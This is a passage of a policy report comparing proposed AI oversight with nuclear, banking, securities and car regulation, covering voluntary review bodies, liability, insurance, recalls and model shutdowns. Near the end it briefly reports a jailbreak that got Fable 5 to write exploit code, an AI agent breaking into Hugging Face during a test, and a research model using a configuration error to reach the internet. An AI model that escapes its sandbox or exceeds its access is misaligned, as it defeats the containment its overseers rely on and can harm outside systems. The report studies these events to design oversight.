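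Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Fortune that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted a precise plan for making them mandatory. The lack of such a plan is the main weakness of Hassabis's proposal. Somebody must decide when the reviews have proved effective, and a board with industry members would have reasons to delay that decision. A law could avoid this by setting in advance the date when reviews become mandatory and allowing a public agency to postpone it once.

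Vinh Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and that its findings could help an attacker. FINRA has never had this problem. They also propose barring AI companies from funding the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry money would pay only for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. This would protect the standards better than merely giving the public seats on the board, since public members can gradually acquire conflicts of interest too.

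David Victor prefers the nuclear model. He argues in the Los Angeles Times that regulation has two functions, learning about new risks and punishing firms that break rules, and that INPO succeeded by sticking to learning. He wants the largest AI firms operating in the United States to start a small consortium and expand it later. He concedes that they would not lend their best engineers, but he thinks enough engineers worry about AI to staff a well-paid independent body. But INPO could concentrate on learning because the NRC did the punishing. Victor doubts that the government can credibly threaten AI companies, so his consortium would begin without the support that INPO needed at Peach Bottom.

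### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 creates no common inspector. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks at each company. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks both, and an independent board committee makes sure that problems get fixed. The accord does not prescribe a test method, though the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

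The government has since added some pressure. In October Trump formed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is building a system for developers to report break-ins and other incidents, and has warned them that it will not tolerate late reports. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

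Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company was to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing its controls. By 31 January 2027, it was to have minimum internal standards for those controls and would "aim" to hold the first board committee review.

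Each auditor would start work a month before the standards were due, which is an odd order. If every company writes its own standards, six auditors could also approve six different levels of safety. The task force could fix much of this by publishing one minimum standard and requiring the auditors to send their reports to the task force.

The table compares these plans with INPO and FINRA.

| Body or plan | Public regulator behind it | Membership | Experts | Strongest penalty |
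|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | The NRC, which can shut a reactor | All operators; the insurer requires it | Own staff and engineers on loan | Poor rating and higher premiums |
| FINRA | The SEC, which approves its rules | Compulsory by law | Own staff | Expulsion |
| Hassabis's body | Federal oversight, by an agency he does not name | Voluntary, then a condition of US release | Own staff, national laboratories and outside auditors | None at first, then exclusion from the US market |
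| Treasury-backed plan | The SEC, in an undefined role | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Victor's consortium | None that he considers credible | Voluntary, starting with the largest firms | Well-paid independent engineers | Pressure from other members |
| White House accord | A task force without power to enforce it | Voluntary; six companies | Each company's own auditor | None |

Of the four AI plans, Hassabis's proposed body comes closest to meeting the conditions, but only in its mandatory phase. The accord is the weakest, though it is the only one that companies have signed.

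None of the plans can create a shared reputation, and it is unclear how much of one AI developers have. The government intervened over new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Eastland and Cook report that both companies considered its demands excessive. That gives them a common interest in predictable rules, but not necessarily a common reputation. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, calls the companies hostages of one another, but he is partly describing a race in which one reckless firm pushes the rest to follow. A utility gained nothing when another utility ran its reactor badly, whereas an AI developer can lose customers to a rival that skips safety work, so it has reason both to want common rules and to break them.

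### Coordination among rivals

Khan objects to self-policing altogether. She argues that consumer protection and negligence law already apply to AI companies, and that Congress should also require testing, add independent supervision and possibly break up the largest firms. She also criticises the idea of exempting AI companies from antitrust law so that they can agree to slow down, and this objection deserves an answer. Her accusation that Dario Amodei wants the companies to police themselves is somewhat unfair, because Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wants a federal agency able to block a release from the first day.

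The Sherman Act bans agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers can usually share accident reports or agree on how to run a test. Agreeing to delay their products is legally much riskier because it restricts supply, and safety concerns may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

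The car industry shows why courts are suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used joint research on exhaust controls to agree not to compete in developing and installing them. The companies settled. Firms can also use a standard to keep out a rival. In the 1980s, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a meeting of a standards association with new members, who voted to keep plastic tubing out of its code.

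FINRA has some protection from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises it. A purely voluntary AI consortium would have little such protection, and the companies cannot count on lenient enforcement. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has warned against companies using safety concerns to obtain rules that shut out competitors, according to Baker Botts.

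Congress could shield developers from antitrust liability when they share safety information, without letting them decide together how fast to compete. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and monitors. An AI version could cover incident reports and test methods, require an official at every meeting and expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. The power to order a slowdown should belong to a public agency. Developers that obeyed its order would not need an antitrust exemption, because they would not be making a private agreement, and courts could review the agency's reasons.

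## Making firms pay for the accidents they cause

Lawsuits can make a company careful even where no inspector is looking. If it has to pay for all the harm it causes, it should keep spending on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. But this incentive is weaker when an accident could cause more harm than the company can pay for, because it can lose no more than it owns.

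Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident. The average damage is $100 million a year. But the company would go bankrupt after paying the first $10 billion, so its own average loss is only $10 million a year. A safety programme that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would prevent an average of $50 million in damage a year but save the owners only $5 million, so they have no financial reason to pay for it.

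Compulsory insurance can correct this. If an insurer covered the whole $100 billion at a premium equal to the average yearly damage, the programme would cut the premium from $100 million to $50 million, and the company would want it. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. With that much cover on top of its own assets, the company would save about $15 million a year from the programme, which is half of what the programme costs.

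Financial security can help even when it covers only part of the potential damage. Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post a bond or other security against the damage they might leave behind. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially. Some of them shut down, and most of their production passed to larger firms with better records.

### The Price-Anderson Act

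In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because they could not get enough insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor operators to carry insurance and limits what the industry must pay for an accident.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of each nuclear site must buy $500 million of liability insurance. Only one pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells it. In 2025 the average premium for a site with a single reactor was about $1.1 million.

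If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all the reactors share the excess equally, wherever the accident happened. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor. The scheme has 95 reactors, the 94 that are running and a retired one in California, so the total is:

$500 million + (95 × $158 million) = about $15.5 billion

A 5% surcharge can raise this to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do. *Senate Report 109-99* describes a duty to do whatever is needed for "full and prompt compensation to the public", but the Act does not say where the money would come from. The industry's share might also arrive slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

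In return for the cap, victims of a serious release of radiation do not have to prove that the owner was careless, because the owner must give up most of its legal defences. The owner is also responsible if a supplier made the mistake, and the insurance covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage.

No American nuclear accident has led to claims large enough to draw on the shared layer of insurance. After Three Mile Island, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and eventually paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs.

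Fukushima was far more expensive, causing over $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half that amount. Japan had no cap, but the plant's owner still could not pay without government help. Removing the American cap would likewise increase what owners owe without making them more able to pay.

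European countries that belong to the Paris Convention rely more on governments. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the convention's minimum amounts as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together. Taxpayers therefore provide more than half of the guaranteed €1.5 billion, which is about a tenth of the American total.

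The American scheme exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from the shared layer. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of insurance, and the federal government would pay for damage above that, up to a limit of $560 million. An AI law that exempted developers below some size could have the same effect, because a small developer can cause a large accident.

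### What the cap is worth, and whether the pool makes plants safer

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. The subsidy's value depends on how often those accidents happen. An accident costing $100 billion would exceed the cap by about $84 billion. If one happens every 100,000 reactor-years, the subsidy is worth $840,000 per reactor per year, rising to $8.4 million if one happens every 10,000.

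Published estimates vary at least as much. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules then in force. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected their calculation and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office suggested about $600,000 in 2008. The lower figures look more plausible, but nobody has enough data on huge accidents to be sure. The comparison also assumes that a company without the cap would pay in full. Many would go bankrupt first, so victims may get more under Price-Anderson than from an ordinary lawsuit.

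Supporters argue that the shared layer also gives owners a reason to watch one another. Reddy, who makes this case in a blog post, suggests that it partly explains why the industry set up its own inspection institute. The incentive is real, because almost all of an owner's expected payment comes from the risk at other plants. If each of the 95 reactors had a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that used up the pool, the owner of one reactor would expect to pay $1.5 million a year, with less than $16,000 of that due to the risk at its own plant.

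But the dates do not fit this explanation well. Congress added the shared layer in 1975, at only $5 million per reactor, and the companies founded the institute four years later, after an accident that never triggered the shared layer. Fear of losing public confidence and of stricter regulation explains the timing better. The pool also charges a careless owner no more than a careful one, and a careless owner mainly risks losing its own plant.

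Insurers try to tell careful owners from careless ones. Trout reports that American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for poor ones. Trout also reports that the insurer's ratings tend to agree with those of the NRC and the industry's institute. But a year's premium is worth roughly one day's electricity from a large reactor, so a surcharge gives owners little incentive to improve. Refusing cover would be a far stronger threat, because a reactor is not allowed to run without it.

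### Bank capital and deposit insurance

Banks have to provide for losses in advance, with capital from their owners. Suppose two banks each have assets of 100, and each loses 6 on bad loans:

| | Bank with capital of 5 | Bank with capital of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before the loss | 100 | 100 |
| Owed to depositors and lenders | 95 | 90 |
| Assets after the loss | 94 | 94 |
| Capital after the loss | −1 | 4 |
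| Result | Cannot repay everyone | Can repay everyone, but needs to rebuild its capital |

Having more capital at stake also makes owners less willing to take bad gambles. In the gamble described earlier, which gains $10 or loses $20 with equal probability, owners with $5 at stake gain $2.50 on average, those with $10 break even, and those with $20 lose $5. This report later considers how much capital is worth its cost, alongside the evidence on bank rules.

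Deposit insurance covers losses that capital does not. The FDIC guarantees up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, for each type of account. Banks pay for this through annual premiums that depend on their risk, from about 2.5 cents to more than 30 cents per $100 of funding other than capital. By law, the FDIC aims to keep a fund of at least 1.35% of insured deposits. That is enough for ordinary failures, and the FDIC can also borrow from the Treasury in a severe crisis.

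Only nine insured banks failed in 1934, the first year of the deposit guarantee, compared with some 9,000 banks over the previous four years. The guarantee wasn't the only reason the runs stopped, since many of the weakest banks had already closed and the economy was recovering.

The guarantee also encourages banks to take more risk. Eight American states had tried deposit insurance early in the twentieth century, and Calomiris and Jaremski (2019) compared their insured banks with uninsured ones nearby. The insured banks attracted deposits, lent more and let their capital shrink relative to their lending. When farm prices fell in the 1920s, many failed, and all eight schemes collapsed.

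The federal deposit insurance fund had a different weakness, because Congress had barred the FDIC from charging healthy banks once the fund reached its target. As a result, most banks paid no premiums from 1996 to 2006. By the end of 2009 the fund was about $21 billion in deficit, and the FDIC had to collect three years of premiums in advance from banks that were struggling themselves. After a few quiet years, an AI disaster fund would face the same pressure to stop charging premiums, so the law creating it should require firms to keep paying.

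### Lawsuits over cars

A person injured by a defective car can sue the maker, usually without proving that the maker was careless. Under the 1966 Act, a maker that meets every federal safety standard can still be liable if a jury decides that the car's design should have been safer.

Lawsuits that would undermine a federal decision are an exception. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 Honda should have had an airbag, because the government had deliberately let makers choose among several kinds of restraint while it phased them in. In 2011 the Court allowed a claim over a Mazda seat that had only a lap belt. Makers had also had a choice in that case, but the government had not considered it important. Legislators should specify which rules in an AI law are minimums, or courts will have to decide case by case.

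Lawsuits can also uncover what a regulator has missed. General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. NHTSA twice considered a formal investigation and decided against it. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of a woman killed in Georgia found that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number. General Motors later paid about $595 million to victims, including the families of 124 people who died.

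Courts handle that kind of case well, since the victims were identifiable, the cause was traceable and the company could pay. Trout points out that lawsuits do relatively little to improve safety when the victims are customers, because customers can also take their business elsewhere. Lawsuits matter more when the victims are strangers to the company.

The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. This should help someone whose AI medical device gives a dangerous result. It would do much less for the victims of an attack a criminal carried out with a model's help, since they would have to link the harm to a defect in the model.

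### What insurers will cover

Until recently most business policies did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered damage it caused. In January 2026 American insurers gained access to standard clauses for excluding generative AI. According to the National Law Review's *Client Alert*, the broadest clause removes cover for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation from a company's general liability policy when they are caused by generative AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so.

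AI risk can still be insured. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes insurers as preparing to exclude it, but a month later *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. Some insurers now sell special AI cover, but only in small amounts. One Munich Re policy has a limit of $50 million, and the head of the AI insurer Testudo said in the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the billions in cover the largest developers want do not exist anywhere.

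Insurers worry most about many claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon thinks they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a fault in a popular model. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI error. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer will pay about $10 million a year and hardly ever more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same model and share its faults, the insurer might pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but in the second case the insurer needs to have $1 billion available.

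Trout thinks that insurers judge the odds of a disaster that has never happened fairly well once they have recognised the danger, but badly when they have not. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they covered terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they were allowing for one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years. The government's 1975 study had put the rate at one in 20,000. Trout cites a later review that found the insurers more accurate, but the American record since then supports them less well. There has been one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, so the insurers were too pessimistic by a factor of about ten and the government too optimistic by a factor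 of about five. This comparison is rough, because later reactors were probably safer and insurers charge extra for uncertainty. It does suggest that insurers will charge too much rather than too little, which is better for public safety.

### Insurance and reserves for AI developers

Trout has worked out the nuclear comparison in more detail than anyone else. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he proposes making frontier developers solely liable, up to a cap, for certain defined catastrophes, whether or not they were careless. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it more careful. Trout now works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund his research.

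Trout's 2025 paper adds an insurance requirement. A few leading developers would each have to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named disasters, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and insurers could not exclude those disasters from the policy. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout expects that no ordinary insurer would sell that much cover, so he argues that the government should encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer that they would own, and threaten to make insurance companies set up a pool if the developers refused.

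Insurers told him that smaller policies, of a few hundred million dollars, might carry annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the amount covered. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford but is at least 20 times the nuclear price per dollar of cover. Requiring every company that uses AI to carry insurance with low limits and many exclusions would be easier to introduce, but it would mostly rearrange the cover they already have.

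When Trout wrote, a $20 billion claim might have bankrupted Anthropic. The company is now preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams, so it could probably raise the money. However, it has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, most of which it cannot cancel, and its shares could lose much of their value after a disaster. Trout considers inability to pay a smaller problem than the race for customers and founders' optimism. An insurance premium helps with optimism because executives have to pay it every year, even though they may not believe a disaster will happen.

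#### A shared pool

A charge on all developers after an accident would follow Price-Anderson most closely, but there are far fewer developers than reactors. Five developers would each have to pay $3 billion to match the nuclear pool. Each would pay a fifth of the charge for any accident, including its own, which would give it a much stronger interest in safety than a reactor owner that pays one share in 95. But the developers are rivals and cannot easily inspect one another. A serious accident might also drive customers and investors away from all the developers when the payments were due.

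#### Reserves

Regulators could instead require developers to keep a reserve, similar to bank capital. The reserve would have to be in safe assets outside the developer's control, since the developer's own shares and models might be worth little after an accident. If investors expected a 10% return and the safe assets earned 4%, a $20 billion reserve would cost $1.2 billion a year. That is 6% of the amount covered, about the same as the low end of the insurance quotes.

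A firm can hold a reserve without finding an insurer, but it then has no outside inspector. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if they had to set aside $20 billion. The comparison with banks is also imperfect, because a bank cannot lose more on its loans than it has lent, while the harm an AI developer can do to other people has no such limit.

#### The government as insurer

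*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes government insurance for losses beyond private coverage, modelled on the nuclear scheme, in exchange for security requirements or premiums. It notes that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit. But an insurer of rare disasters can expect to profit until one happens, so this is little evidence that the government charged the right price.

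The old nuclear fees did not reward care. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) explains that the government set them by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so an owner could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant. Trout proposes charging AI developers a fee for each large training run, based on how dangerous experts think the run is.

The experts, including the developers, would answer a survey and predict how others would answer. Those whose answer proved more common than predicted would earn a bonus. If the group expected 20% to call a disaster likely and 30% did, those 30% would get the bonus. This should reward honesty on average, because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others expect. But it works only if people expect most others to be honest too, and developers would have a reason to lie because they would want a low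 fee. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when setting its own fee. That would reduce the incentive to lie, but even if all the experts are honest, they can be wrong, and nobody can check their estimates against a record of disasters.

### Harm that money cannot repair

The economic case for liability assumes that, after an accident, there will still be people to pay compensation and to receive it. The Common Dreams article calls for licensing because nobody could pay for a catastrophe, but it would still require insurance for plausible harms. It would also make executives who override safety findings personally liable, without insurance cover. Trout accepts that governments could not pay for human extinction either.

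He replies that insurance can prevent harm as well as pay for it. Cyber insurers already require customers to use stronger log-in checks, and an AI insurer could require protection against hidden instructions that hijack a model. Car insurers fund crash tests, and in 1983 they fought the government in the Supreme Court over its cancellation of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. Precautions against a $5 billion accident might also make a much worse one less likely.

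This is a good reason to require insurance, but insurers have had mixed success inspecting the firms they cover. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use the record of computer-crime insurance to argue that insurers would struggle to tell safe AI developers from dangerous ones. Trout answers that even crude premiums, based on a developer's size and where customers use its models, would discourage reckless growth. They would, but a developer whose premium doesn't depend on its safety record has little reason to improve that record.

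An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. With a $2 billion policy, it loses the same amount whether an accident costs $3 billion or $300 billion. It will therefore pay for precautions that make accidents rarer, but not for those that only keep a bad accident from becoming a terrible one, such as emergency shutdown plans and limits on how far a model can spread. A public regulator would have to require those.

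## Ordering recalls, shutdowns and takeovers

A regulator also needs the power to stop damage from spreading after something goes wrong. How quickly it can do this depends on the product. A recalled car stays on the road until its owner brings it in. A reactor shuts down in seconds but still needs cooling, and a failed bank still has to pay its depositors. A developer can withdraw an AI model within hours if the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the developer's own computers and customers use it over the internet.

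### Recalling a car

NHTSA looks for defects in drivers' complaints, crash data, and the figures on deaths, injuries and warranty claims that makers must send it. No set number of complaints triggers an investigation, according to *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*. If a pattern looks serious, investigators open a preliminary evaluation, which NHTSA aims to finish in four months, and ask the maker for its records. They may then close the case, obtain a recall or begin an engineering analysis, which NHTSA aims to finish in 12 months. If the maker still refuses a recall, the agency can order one after a public meeting, but may have to defend the order in court.

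A maker that finds a defect itself must report it to the agency within five working days. It then has 60 days to notify owners, and it must offer a free remedy and report its progress for years afterwards. Makers start most recalls. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counts 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, of which the agency influenced only 102. But those covered 14.8 million of the 29.3 million vehicles recalled, so the agency matters most in large, expensive recalls.

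Many recalled vehicles are never repaired. For recalls from 2018 to 2022, NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that the main manufacturers had repaired 62.1% of the vehicles by the fifth quarterly report. The manufacturers supply this figure, and the agency cannot verify it.

Remote software updates spare owners the trip to a dealer. Between 2021 and 2025, recalls remedied at least partly by such updates covered about 21 million vehicles, or 14% of all those recalled. But a fast repair may not work well. In December 2023 Tesla recalled some 2 million cars and sent them an update meant to keep drivers attentive while using its Autopilot system. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because crashes had continued.

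### The ignition switch

In 2002 an engineer at General Motors approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the switch, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The company had reports of stalling by the time the Chevrolet Cobalt went on sale in 2004. It considered a fix in 2005 but rejected it, partly because of the cost. Its engineers classified stalling as a nuisance for customers rather than a safety defect.

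In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper linked the switch to a fatal crash in which the airbags had not opened. NHTSA had the trooper's report, but its investigators did not understand how the switch affected the airbags. They decided against a formal investigation that year and again in 2010. A later audit, which the National Law Review summarises, found that carmakers were inconsistent in sorting their early-warning reports into broad categories, and that the agency did not use standard statistical methods to tell real patterns from chance.

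General Motors finally began the recall in February 2014 and extended it to 2.6 million cars. It compensated the victims, including the families of the 124 people who died, and paid NHTSA a fine of $35 million. That was the legal maximum at the time and equal to about two hours of the company's revenue that year. In 2015 it paid $900 million to settle a criminal case over concealing the defect. The same year, Congress raised the maximum civil fine to $105 million, which is still small for a company of that size.

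### A robotaxi company loses its permit

General Motors owned Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played a video of the crash, but did not mention the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that a bad internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and believed the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November.

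Cruise's federal and state fines came to only about $2 million. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Losing its permit and the public's trust did Cruise far more damage than the fines, which is a good argument for giving an AI regulator the power to suspend permission when a company hides information.

Part of the federal penalty was for incomplete reports under a 2021 NHTSA order. The order covers crashes in which an automated driving system, or a system that both steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision, was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. Operators of fully automated vehicles must also report lesser crashes monthly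 if the damage reaches $1,000. The order does not require companies to report distance driven, so the reports alone are not enough to compare their crash rates.

### Shutting down a reactor

The operator usually shuts a reactor down without waiting for an NRC order, because the licence already requires the shutdown. Many licences, for example, have allowed about three days to repair a broken emergency diesel generator. If the generator still does not work after that, the operator must start shutting the reactor down, whatever the lost electricity costs.

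The NRC can also order a shutdown that takes effect immediately. In March 1979 it closed five plants after learning that a computer program had miscalculated how well their pipes would withstand an earthquake, although no pipe had broken. The agency must give its reasons in writing, and the operator can ask for a hearing and argue that the evidence does not justify acting immediately.

Restarting can take much longer. At Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where acid ate into the reactor lid, an NRC panel set conditions for restarting. FirstEnergy had to replace the lid and show that its managers would now put safety ahead of production. The NRC let the plant restart in March 2004, two years after workers found the hole, and required outside assessments for another five years.

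### Closing a bank over a weekend

Bank regulators in the 1980s often let failing savings banks keep operating, and the losses grew. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a set of restrictions that tighten as a bank's capital falls. The table uses the simplest measure, capital as a share of total assets. Banks must also pass tests that give more weight to riskier assets.

| Capital | Category | What the law requires |
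|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | Well capitalised | No special restrictions |
| 4% to 5% | Adequately capitalised | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| 3% to 4% | Undercapitalised | The bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild capital |
| Below 3% | Significantly undercapitalised | Regulators must go further, for example by forcing a share sale or replacing managers |
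| 2% or less | Critically undercapitalised | Regulators must normally take over the bank within 90 days |

These triggers make it harder for officials to delay, but they depend on losses showing up gradually in the accounts. A bank with capital of 5 and assets of 100 counts as well capitalised, but a sudden loss of 6 would make it insolvent before any restriction applied. Silicon Valley Bank was officially well capitalised until it failed.

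When a bank is about to fail, the FDIC confidentially invites other banks to bid for it. The authority that chartered the bank closes it, usually on a Friday evening, and appoints the FDIC as receiver. As receiver, the FDIC controls the bank and can sell it or wind it down. FDIC staff sort out the accounts over the weekend, and the branches typically open on Monday under the buyer's name. Customers can keep using their cards and cheques, while shareholders usually lose everything.

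If a failed bank has no buyer yet, the FDIC can run it through a temporary "bridge bank". It did this with Silicon Valley Bank on 13 March 2023, the day after the government promised to protect all deposits, and found a buyer two weeks later.

### Switching off a hosted model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

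On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

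The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes no independent finding on this point but reports the account of David Sacks, the former White House adviser, that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough that other researchers could check it if they had the Amazon report.

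Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. The conditions required Anthropic to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce can reimpose the controls if it decides that Anthropic has not kept its promises.

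The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether they can cover remote use of a model, since the user receives answers, not the model itself. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, although the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible on its face but wants Congress to set standards and a process.

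At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) also reports that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies.

The government may sometimes have to act within hours, so the speed of the order is easier to defend than its lack of procedure. The NRC's emergency powers suggest a better arrangement. An AI regulator could suspend a model immediately, but it would have to give written reasons, in secret if necessary, and list the conditions for restoring access. The suspension would lapse unless a judge approved it within a few days.

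Current bills differ sharply on these powers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, while robotaxi companies have five days to report a serious crash. The bill was prompted by an incident in July, when an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. It would probably not cover a similar incident, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and models that the developer does not offer to others.

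Anthropic's own draft bill would make it much harder for the government to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could do so only if the model could foreseeably, in the near future, kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge. The draft would prevent a repeat of June, but it could also leave the government waiting for a court during a real emergency. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that critics doubt anyone would ever use the power, and that Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

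### Halting a training run

Developers have stopped their own work without being ordered to. OpenAI slowed its frontier training in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for computer security. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

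During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and some routes to the internet. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is a significant delay in an industry where the leading model typically stays ahead for about seven weeks.

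But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart, which the owner of Davis-Besse could not do. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in its internal systems earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A regulator could let the company decide whether to pause and still require an outside check before it resumes.

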